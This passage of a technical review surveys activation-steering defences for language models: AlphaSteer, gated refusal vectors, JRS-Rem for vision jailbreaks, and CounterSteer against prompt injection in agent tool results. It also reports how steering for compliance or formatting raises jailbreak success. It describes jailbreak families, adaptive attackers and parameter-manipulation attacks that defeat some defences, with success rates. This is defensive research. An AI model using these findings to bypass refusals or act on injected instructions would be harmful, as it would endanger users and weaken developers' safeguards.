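The columns of $\hat U$ are the eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^\top$ with an eigenvalue of zero. These are the directions in which the harmless activations have no component. The method then finds $\tilde\Delta$ by regularised least squares:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \lVert\tilde\Delta P H_m - R\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the output for harmful prompts close to $r$, while the second keeps the matrix small so that it does not fit the examples too closely.

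A case with two numbers per activation shows how this works. Suppose two harmless prompts have activations (2, 0) and (5, 0), two harmful ones have (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the refusal vector is (4, 2). Then

$$H_bH_b^\top = \begin{pmatrix}29&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

if $\beta$ is negligible. For the harmless activation (5, 0), $\Delta h$ is (0, 0), so steering changes nothing at any strength. For both harmful activations, $\Delta h$ is (4, 2), the full refusal vector. A new activation at (5, 0.5) gets (1, 0.5), a quarter of the vector, whether the prompt behind it is harmful or not.

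Harmless activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen share of the smallest ones as zero. A larger share gives more directions for constructing the refusal vector but protects harmless activations less exactly.

The AlphaSteer paper tests its method against seven published types of jailbreak, applied to 100 harmful questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The utility score averages four results: the share of safe but suspicious-sounding questions that the model answers, a comparison of its answers with those of the unsteered model, and accuracy on two maths tests. The plain vector is the same refusal vector added to every input.

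| Model | Attacks stopped: unsteered | Plain vector | AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered | Plain vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The plain vector stopped practically every attack but made the models nearly useless. With it, Llama answered only 4% of the safe questions, compared with 91% under AlphaSteer. On Llama, AlphaSteer stopped at least 92% of attacks for each of six attack types, but only 63% for the seventh.

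How well AlphaSteer protects harmless prompts also depends on the examples in $H_b$. It lowered Mistral-7B's exam accuracy in PatchBench, perhaps because exam questions have a larger component outside the protected directions than those examples did.

### A gated defence on Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested refusal steering on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Instead of using attention, such models carry information from earlier tokens in a state that they update at each step. Bosco and Srinivasan added a gate, a linear classifier that reads the model's activations once per prompt. If it flags the prompt as harmful, the software adds a refusal vector throughout the answer. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

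Attack success depended heavily on the source of the vector. Bosco and Srinivasan computed one vector from the output of a block before the model adds it to the residual stream, and another from the residual stream itself. With pushes of equal size, attack success was 6% with the first vector and 100% with the second, which mostly produced broken text.

The gate was tested on 200 harmful requests in each of three families of fixed jailbreak prompts. The last column shows refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

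| Defence | Prefix injection | Roleplay | Fictional framing | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Vector on every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Vector behind the gate | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The gate removed the false refusals that steering had added, without weakening the defence. Three in ten roleplay attacks still succeeded, but the rate was the same when every prompt received the vector, so the gate can't have caused these failures. Adding the vector must have failed to produce a refusal. A second direction helped against roleplay attacks but not against other attacks. On Mistral-7B, the single vector did not improve the defence against roleplay.

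The false refusal rate of 12% was also measured under favourable conditions, because the harmless prompts came from the same source as the classifier's training data. On a harder set of harmless prompts from another source, the gated model refused 46.3%. A much simpler method, returning a standard refusal whenever the same classifier flagged a prompt, gave a rate of 47.5% and defended equally well. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the gate adds no defensive strength. Their experiment supports the claim that the direction controls refusal, but a developer who only wants protection could use the classifier alone.

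### Removing the shift that an image causes

A defence can also undo what an attack does to the activations. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, often answer harmful requests that they would refuse as text alone. Even a blank image raised the success of harmful prompts on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28% on one dataset. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model still recognises such requests as harmful. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings, and a linear classifier could distinguish the activations of answered harmful requests from those of refused requests and harmless ones.

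Their defence, JRS-Rem, first computes a direction $d$ of length one that points from the average activation of refused requests to that of successful attacks. It then compares the activation with the image, $h$, to the activation for the text alone, $h_{\text{text}}$, and removes the part of the difference that lies along $d$:

$$s = d\cdot(h-h_{\text{text}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h - s\,d$$

If the activation is (1, 2) for the text alone and (4, 6) with the image, and $d$ is (1, 0), then $s$ is 3 and the corrected activation is (1, 6). The second number stays at 6, which may reflect what the image shows. On harmless inputs, $s$ was close to zero on average, so the correction should have little effect there. Wei and colleagues report that the method made three models safer and preserved their performance on ordinary tasks. It adds computation because it must also process the text without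 the image.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AlphaSteer and KL-then-steer were tested against published attacks that nobody had redesigned in response to the steering. The same was true of the trigger strings in the 2019 detoxification test. An attacker who can observe the defended model will refine whichever attempts work.

How far steering lowers attack success depends on what the attacker can see. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, while a white-box attacker has the weights, and perhaps the steering vector, and can compute gradients through the defence. White-box access is realistic for open-weight models, though an attacker who runs a private copy can simply switch the steering off. Testing with white-box access is still useful because it shows whether the defence relies on secrecy.

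In a white-box test on Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan optimised an addition to each of 100 harmful prompts against the classifier and the steering together. The classifier still flagged all 100 prompts, and attack success was 1%, compared with 15% without the defence. The same attack weakened the classifier on a transformer, so the result may not carry over to other architectures. Some activation-based defences have failed against adaptive attackers.

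### Injected instructions in agents

Agents are language models that act through tools such as email and web browsers. These tools can return text written by strangers, so an attacker can place instructions in it. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls part of what the agent reads, but not the user's request or the system prompt.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, September 2026) defends agents by steering only the tokens of tool results. The direction comes from pairs of episodes that differ in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. Russinovich kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injected instructions and adding it made the model follow more. Russinovich could not test the second condition on one of the five models because it already followed every injected instruction. The software subtracts the direction at every token of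 every tool result as the model reads it, then restores each activation's original length. The steering is always on, so an attacker has no classifier to deceive. The model's own tokens are not steered, but they draw on the altered keys and values in the cache.

The table gives results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, for a fixed set of 180 attacks. The last column is the share of normal task performance that remained when no one attacked the agent.

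| Model | Attack success, undefended | Defended | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B completed only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with, so it had little performance to lose. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks still succeeded only when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved material. Obeying them is arguably what the user asked for, and Russinovich did not design the defence to prevent it. No attack succeeded in the other 141 cases.

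The benchmark probably understates how much steering impairs agents that have to reason about what they read. When Russinovich placed exam questions inside steered text on gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on school maths did not change, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points and compliance with precise instructions fell by 15.2. On AgentDojo, two random directions of the same size reduced ordinary performance more than the fitted direction did. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the size of the change, and a better direction might not avoid it.

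Russinovich then tested attackers that adapt to the defence. One automated attacker repeatedly rewrote its injected text against the live, defended agent. Within six rounds, it succeeded in 67% of cases on the undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73% and 18.8%. These defended rates are more than twice those on the fixed set, mainly because the new attacks were harder to stop even before rewriting. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's starting texts already succeeded in 14.7% of cases, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 points, though a longer search might add more.

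An attacker with the exact steering vector and gradients through the defended model succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. This is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak, because on the undefended model the same optimised texts succeeded in 22 cases, fewer than the 26 for plain injected instructions. Russinovich also replayed attacks that people had written against other systems for a public competition. They succeeded in 128 of 2,052 episodes without the defence and in none with it, but they were not adapted to this defence. Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air were not tested against adaptive attacks.

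### The weakness that remained

CounterSteer was much less effective against parameter manipulation, in which the agent uses the right tool but enters a value the attacker chose. For instance, it might pay the bill the user asked it to pay, but to the wrong account. In a tool hijack, by contrast, the attacker makes the agent call a different tool.

Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each test case on gpt-oss-20b, with 18 cases of each type, and counted a case as broken if any wording worked. With CounterSteer, only 0.7% of individual tool hijack attempts succeeded, but they broke 3 of the 18 cases. This is close to the rate expected by chance, since 24 independent attempts at 0.7% have a 16% probability of at least one success. The average success rate of single attempts can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

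The results for parameter manipulation were worse:

| Defence | Cases broken, of 18 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 70.8% |
| Marking tool results in the prompt | 18 | 59.5% |
| Removing suspect entries from the cache | 17 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign, a fine-tuned model | 1 | 0.2% |

The defence must have protected some cases well and others poorly, because five resisted every wording. If all cases were equally vulnerable, 24 attempts at a success rate of 30.3% would almost certainly have broken every one. SecAlign did far better, but it was trained on the families of wording used in this search, and it requires new weights.

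A likely reason for the weakness is that an attack's outcome is settled too late for CounterSteer to change it. Russinovich trained linear classifiers to predict from the activations whether an attack would succeed. They did no better than chance on the prompt, including the injected text. They became accurate only when the model was writing the manipulated value, scoring 0.82 to 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By then the model had often quoted the injected text in its reasoning, which CounterSteer does not alter.

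When the generated tokens were steered as well, the search still broke 11 of the 18 cases, down from 13. Other classifiers might find an earlier trace of the decision, but Russinovich recommends a check outside the model that accepts a sensitive value only if it came from the user or a source the user named.

### Can a hostile prompt cancel a steered concept?

An attacker may also try to undo steering unrelated to refusal. *Steerable by Design*, from November 2026, tested this by steering models towards 50 AxBench concepts and letting an attacker add text to the user's instruction to remove the concept from the model's replies. The attacker saw only those replies. For each concept, it could propose up to eight additions and kept only those that lowered the concept score. The table gives concept scores out of 2.

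| Model and method | Before the attack | After it | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, low-rank adaptation | 0.95 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, difference of means | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |
| SmolLM3-3B, low-rank adaptation | 0.90 | 0.52 | 58% |
| SmolLM3-3B, difference of means | 0.55 | 0.41 | 75% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow steering prompts | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
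| Model with built-in controls | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |

The share of the score kept after the attack overstates resistance, because both Qwen and SmolLM3 score about 0.29 without any steering. Relative to that unsteered score, the attack removed almost all of a prompt's effect on these models. On Qwen, the difference of means kept about three quarters of what it had added to the unsteered score, and low-rank adaptation kept a third. On SmolLM3, the difference of means kept just under half.

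As in Macocco and colleagues' toxicity tests, the vector may have held up better than the prompt because it acts regardless of what else the input contains.

The attack removed the concept with little loss of fluency. No method's fluency score fell by more than 0.03 points, and under prompting the score rose from 1.56 to 1.71 on Qwen. The difference of means kept more of the concept, but its text was already poor before the attack. At the strength used on Qwen, the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction following was 0.92, compared with 1.77 for the unsteered model.

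The model with built-in controls avoids much of this trade-off. During pretraining, it learned to predict text using 844 control signals that describe the content of the upcoming passage. A separate encoder processes these signals, and the part that generates text can read the encoder's output but not change it. Text in the prompt therefore can't directly overwrite the signals.

This model kept its lead against stronger attackers. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning removed 2 of the 37 concepts that had been successfully steered in it, compared with 21 of 47 in the Pythia model trained on steering prompts. Against a white-box attacker that could use input vectors matching no real word, this model kept 81% of its concept score, while the trained Pythia models kept 33–42%. The protection largely disappeared when the attacker could write vectors directly into the model's inner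 layers, which an ordinary user cannot do.

### Why these rates cannot be ranked together

The attack success rates of 2–8% with AlphaSteer and 17.7% with KL-then-steer can't be compared directly, because the unsteered models were not equally vulnerable. Attacks succeeded on 20.3% of prompts for unsteered Llama-2 in the KL-then-steer study, and on about 79% for unsteered Qwen2.5-7B in the AlphaSteer study. Comparing relative reductions would not solve the problem, because the attacks that still succeed after good safety training may be the hardest to stop.

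Different judge models can score the same text differently. The success rate of prefix injection on the undefended Falcon-Mamba was 98% with one judge model and 78% with another. Bosco and Srinivasan measured an agreement of only 72.8% among four judges.

Steering that makes every answer incoherent can look like a complete failure or a perfect defence, depending on how the judge scores incoherent text. In one test of Conditional Activation Steering on Falcon-Mamba, the judge scored every attack as successful, although fewer than one in ten of the answers were coherent. Stickland and colleagues, by contrast, told their judge to count nonsense as entirely harmless.

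The definition of success matters just as much. CounterSteer reports 13 of 18 parameter manipulation cases as broken, counting any case in which the attacker's content influenced the targeted value. Only 1 of the 18 counted under a stricter rule that required the attacker's exact text.

The same method can perform very differently across studies. Conditional Activation Steering hardly affected exam scores in PatchBench, but in the AlphaSteer experiments, all three models scored zero on both maths tests when using it, because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. Its results depend on the threshold that triggers it, and each team set up its own version.

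To rank defences fairly, researchers need to test them on the same model with the same attacks and judge, and measure how much ordinary performance each one loses. Russinovich made such a comparison on gpt-oss-20b. A filter that deletes suspicious tool results allowed 1.1% of attacks to succeed, compared with 9.1% for CounterSteer in the same series of runs. But the agent kept only 58% of its ordinary performance with the filter, compared with 91% with CounterSteer. Another filter preserved all ordinary performance but allowed 20.5% of attacks to succeed. Which of the three is best depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

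## When steering for another purpose makes attacks easier

Most developers steer for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as tone, format or fewer needless refusals. Steering towards refusal makes a model harder to jailbreak, so a vector that happens to push away from refusal could make jailbreaking easier, even if it was built only from harmless examples. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Externalities* with two vectors that a company might deploy. Their attackers saw only the model's answers and could not change the steering.

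### Small gains for users, large gains for attackers

The first vector was meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues computed it from 100 everyday instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing answer. The second vector, which made models answer in JSON, came from the difference in activations between requests with and without a JSON instruction. The method sets every token's projection onto this vector to the average for requests with the instruction, so the developer doesn't have to choose a steering strength.

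Both vectors did their job, though on 100 prompts per test the compliance vector prevented only two or three refusals on the Llama models:

| Model | Valid JSON, unsteered | With JSON vector | Harmless requests refused, unsteered | With compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61% | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% | 69% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 69% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

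Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests. When the requests were undisguised, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, which has no obvious connection to refusal, raised it on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attacker that revised its requests based on the model's answers succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

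Two other automated attackers, tested on 50 requests each, were less successful against Llama-2. The compliance vector raised their success rates from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, and the JSON vector raised them from the same baselines to 14% and 26%. These differences amount to two to seven requests, so any one of them could be due to chance, although all four are increases.

The results for the compliance vector may exaggerate the risk to a careful developer. Xiong and colleagues chose its strength in a trial, favouring good answers to harmless questions and few refusals of harmful ones. A developer who wanted the model to keep refusing harmful questions would probably have chosen a lower strength.

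The measured effect also depends on which classifier identifies refusals. On a second set of harmful questions, one classifier labeled 25% of unsteered Llama-3's answers as refusals, while another labeled 86%. By the second classifier's count, the JSON vector lowered refusals by only 3 to 5 percentage points across the three models, while the compliance vector lowered them by 7 to 56.

### Effects in both directions

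In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited contrastive vectors for nine behaviours on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two fixed attack prompts, at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

Depending on the behaviour, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised it, while steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Reversing the sign of a steering vector roughly reversed its effect.

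The name of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety. A lower attack success rate is not always an improvement, because the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests. A vector for self-awareness, which makes a model more confident about its abilities with text, reduced false refusals but made attacks easier.

Incomprehensible answers do not explain these results. Li and colleagues excluded them from the attack success rate, and such answers made up less than 5% of the total in nearly all test runs. A developer who checked only fluency would therefore have missed the weaker resistance to attack.

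Li and colleagues report that larger models are more sensitive. The table shows the average change in attack success in either direction, in percentage points, across all behaviours and strengths:

| Model | Plain requests | First attack prompt | Second attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

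Sensitivity grew with size only when the request came inside an attack prompt, and on the first prompt the 32B model changed less than the 14B model. The same multiplier can also steer one model more strongly than another, so size may not be the cause.

### Safety tests that miss the damage

A developer might test a steered model on harmful requests, find that it still refuses them and conclude that it is safe. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, show why this is not enough. They ask whether steering changes only what it is supposed to change, a property they call specificity, and divide it into three kinds:

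- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. When the aim is to reduce false refusals, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that it also keeps this related behaviour under unfamiliar conditions, such as jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé III steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests that sound harmful. They compared five methods, including a difference of means and ReFT-r1, and gave each method some way to preserve refusals of harmful requests. For the jailbreak test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 published jailbreak prompts. The table gives the unsteered percentage and, in brackets, the range of changes in percentage points across the five methods.

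| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

Steering mostly preserved general specificity. The one significant loss came from a trained vector on Qwen, which cut accuracy on the MMLU exam from 62% to 33%. Steering also preserved control specificity fairly well, apart from drops of 7 to 10 points with some methods on the Llama models. But it never preserved robust specificity, since all five methods made all four models less safe under jailbreaks. The paper's abstract reports the same pattern for a second use of steering, which is to stop models from making claims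 their source text does not support.

Goyal and Daumé III chose each steering strength by comparing answers to harmless and harmful requests, without testing any jailbreaks. A reasonably careful developer might do the same. The settings they chose looked safe on plain requests but were not safe against attackers.

### Why refusals give way

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering weakens safety mainly by changing the first few tokens of an answer. Earlier research suggests that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. A model usually continues as it began, whether it began by refusing or by complying. A vector that makes compliant or JSON-style openings more likely can therefore change the whole answer.

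As evidence, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions at each position. The divergence was highest over the first few tokens and then fell quickly. This fits the explanation, but KL divergence measures only the size of a change, not whether refusals became less likely. Also, by the later positions the answer is already complying, so either version of the model is less likely to refuse there.

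Xiong and colleagues also examined how the model represents requests. Without steering, a linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer of Llama-3, the compliance vector moved 61% of harmful requests to the harmless side and the JSON vector moved 58%. Yet the compliance vector lowered this model's refusals by 56 points, while the JSON vector lowered them by 3. The share of requests that cross the boundary on the map is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. Xiong and colleagues treat the map as an illustration.

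Goyal and Daumé III found that, before any steering, jailbreak prompts move the model's activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. Steering for compliance then pushes the activations further in the same direction. This would explain why their steered models still refused plain harmful requests but complied with disguised ones.

Li and colleagues tested a more specific cause, overlap with the refusal direction. A vector that points partly against refusal will reduce refusal as a side effect. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with its effect on attack success under the first attack prompt. On Qwen2.5-14B, for each 0.1 increase in similarity, attack success rose about 18 points less per unit of steering strength. The sixth model, the 3B, showed this relationship only in the other two conditions.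 Each correlation comes from only nine vectors.

Removing this overlap restores only part of the lost safety. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by 15–25% in the larger models and 11% in the smallest. A single direction can predict the damage well but account for little of it, because a vector that opposes one refusal direction probably opposes others too. Later layers may also rebuild the part they removed.

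### Learning which direction to remove

One possible remedy is to include harmful requests in the examples. Xiong and colleagues built a vector from 50 harmless requests with willing answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama-3, plain harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time with this vector. In the same experiment, they succeeded 36% of the time with the pure compliance vector and 4% without steering. Against the automated attacker, the rates were 76% with the mixed vector, 93% with the pure compliance vector and 73% without steering. But the model still refused 1% of harmless requests with the mixed vector, compared with 2% without steering, so little of the already small benefit remained.

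Goyal and Daumé III had less success with similar examples. Difference-of-means steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety under jailbreaks by 28 points, whether or not the examples included refusals of harmful requests.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, correct a finished vector instead. They look for one direction $\hat r$, of length one, whose removal makes the steered model safe again. They subtract the part of the steering vector $v$ that lies along it and restore the original length:

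$$\tilde v = v - (\hat r\cdot v)\,\hat r, \qquad v^* = \tilde v\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert\tilde v\rVert}$$

The earlier audit took its direction from activations on harmful and harmless requests. Here, training finds the direction by testing what happens when the software removes it. Three terms guide the search:

- The safety term compares refusals of harmful requests under the corrected vector with those of the unsteered model.
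- The effect term is the KL divergence between the outputs of the corrected and original vectors on prompts about the intended behaviour.
- The false-refusal term penalises extra refusals of harmless requests.

The safety and false-refusal terms use the formula for KL divergence but sum it over only a small set of tokens common in refusals. Suppose the set contains one token and the unsteered model gives it a probability of 0.8. The safety term is $0.8\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.11, if steering lowers this probability to 0.2, and about −0.09 if steering raises it to 0.9. Unlike the full KL divergence, this partial sum can be negative, so training can reward a model for refusing more than it did without steering.

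The search minimises the safety term while keeping the other two within limits:

$$\min_{\hat r}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}}\le\varepsilon_e,\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{false refusal}}\le 0$$

To solve this, Li and Kasneci add the two limited terms to the safety term, multiplying each limited term by an adjustable weight. After every training step, a weight rises if its term is above the limit and falls if it is below. This method, called primal-dual optimisation, saves the developer from setting the weights by hand, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting direction is the best possible or that it meets both limits exactly.

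The limits are essential. When Li and Kasneci removed both for one Llama vector, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended behaviour became weaker than without steering.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the intended behaviour lies along the first coordinate, the steering vector is (5, 0), and the refusal direction to be removed partly opposes the behaviour. The table shows three degrees of overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction.

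| Refusal direction | Cosine similarity with the vector | After removal | At the original length | Intended push kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.28 | (4.61, 1.34) | (4.8, 1.4) | 96% |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | −0.60 | (3.2, 2.4) | (4, 3) | 80% |
| (−0.96, 0.28) | −0.96 | (0.39, 1.34) | (1.4, 4.8) | 28% |

As in the earlier example of cheerfulness and informality, removing the overlap leaves a vector perpendicular to the other direction, here refusal, so it no longer pushes against refusal. Removal also weakens the push along the vector's original direction, and restoring the vector's length recovers part of that loss. In the second row, the push rises from 3.2 to 4, four fifths of the original 5. If the vector and the refusal direction have cosine similarity $c$, the share of the original push kept after restoring the length is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A moderate overlap therefore reduces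 the push only slightly, but a vector that works mainly by suppressing refusal loses most of its effect.

The correction can also strengthen the intended behaviour. Suppose the original vector is (4, −3), where the first number is the push toward the intended behaviour and the second is the push toward refusal. Removing the component along the refusal direction, (0, 1), gives (4, 0), and restoring the original length gives (5, 0). The direction removed can also be one learned in training that differs from refusal. Removing the component along (0.6, −0.8) from (4, −3) and restoring the length gives (4, 3), which has the same intended push but now pushes toward refusal. This is one way a corrected vector can make a model safer than it was without steering.

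### Results on unseen attacks

Li and Kasneci tested steering vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Training used harmful requests, both as written and inside three fixed attack prompts. The tests added three automated attacks not used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate across all seven conditions and three behaviours, at a steering strength of 1.

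| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The correction also reduced the success of the three unseen attacks. The original vectors raised average attack success across the three by 9 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 21 on Qwen2.5-14B and 12 on Llama. With the corrected vectors, average success was 9 points below the unsteered level on the smaller Qwen model and 1 to 2 points above it on the other two. These were existing attack methods, so the test doesn't show how well the correction would work against an attacker who knew which direction it had removed.

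On Qwen2.5-7B, both adding and subtracting the corrected vector lowered average attack success below the unsteered level for most attacks. A simple push along a refusal direction can't explain this, because reversing the push should reverse its effect. Training covered both signs, which may have favoured vectors that reduce attack success with either sign. Some attack prompts may also be so finely matched to the unsteered model that almost any change disrupts them.

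The correction mostly preserved the intended effect. On average, the corrected vectors had 105% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B and 113% on Llama. Before correction, a vector for concise answers, which is closer to everyday uses of steering, raised average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B by 8 points. After correction, attack success was 12 points below the unsteered level, and the answers were just as short.

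### Where the correction fell short

On Qwen2.5-14B, the corrected vectors kept only about 75% of the intended effect when added at positive strength. Part of this loss depended on $\varepsilon_e$, which sets how much of the effect training may give up for safety. For power-seeking on this model, the original vector raised the behaviour score by 1.64 points out of 10. The corrected vector raised it by 1.52 under the strictest limit, with attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered level, and by 0.65 under the loosest, with attack success 4.0 points below. Most of the safety gain was therefore possible with little loss of the intended effect.

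Removing more than one direction did not help. For power-seeking on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions lowered attack success by another 2 points but cut the intended effect by more than half.

Li and Kasneci report that attack success stayed within 5 points of the unsteered level for every model, attack and strength, but those figures are averages over the three behaviours. For corrigibility on Llama at the high strength of 1.5, one attack still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, down from 47 points with the original vector.

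Each vector also needs its own correction, which takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre processor for the smaller models. Li and Kasneci tried to avoid this step for sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B by removing the average of the directions they had learned for the other three behaviours. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success 10.6 points above the unsteered level. Removing the average direction reduced that increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for sycophancy brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

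None of these vectors was meant to reduce refusals, unlike Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector. A vector with that purpose is probably the hardest kind to correct, because the intended effect and the loss of safety both come from refusing less. The Llama results hint at this difficulty. The original self-awareness vector happened to reduce false refusals of borderline requests by 4.4 points, but the corrected vector reduced them by only 0.2 points.
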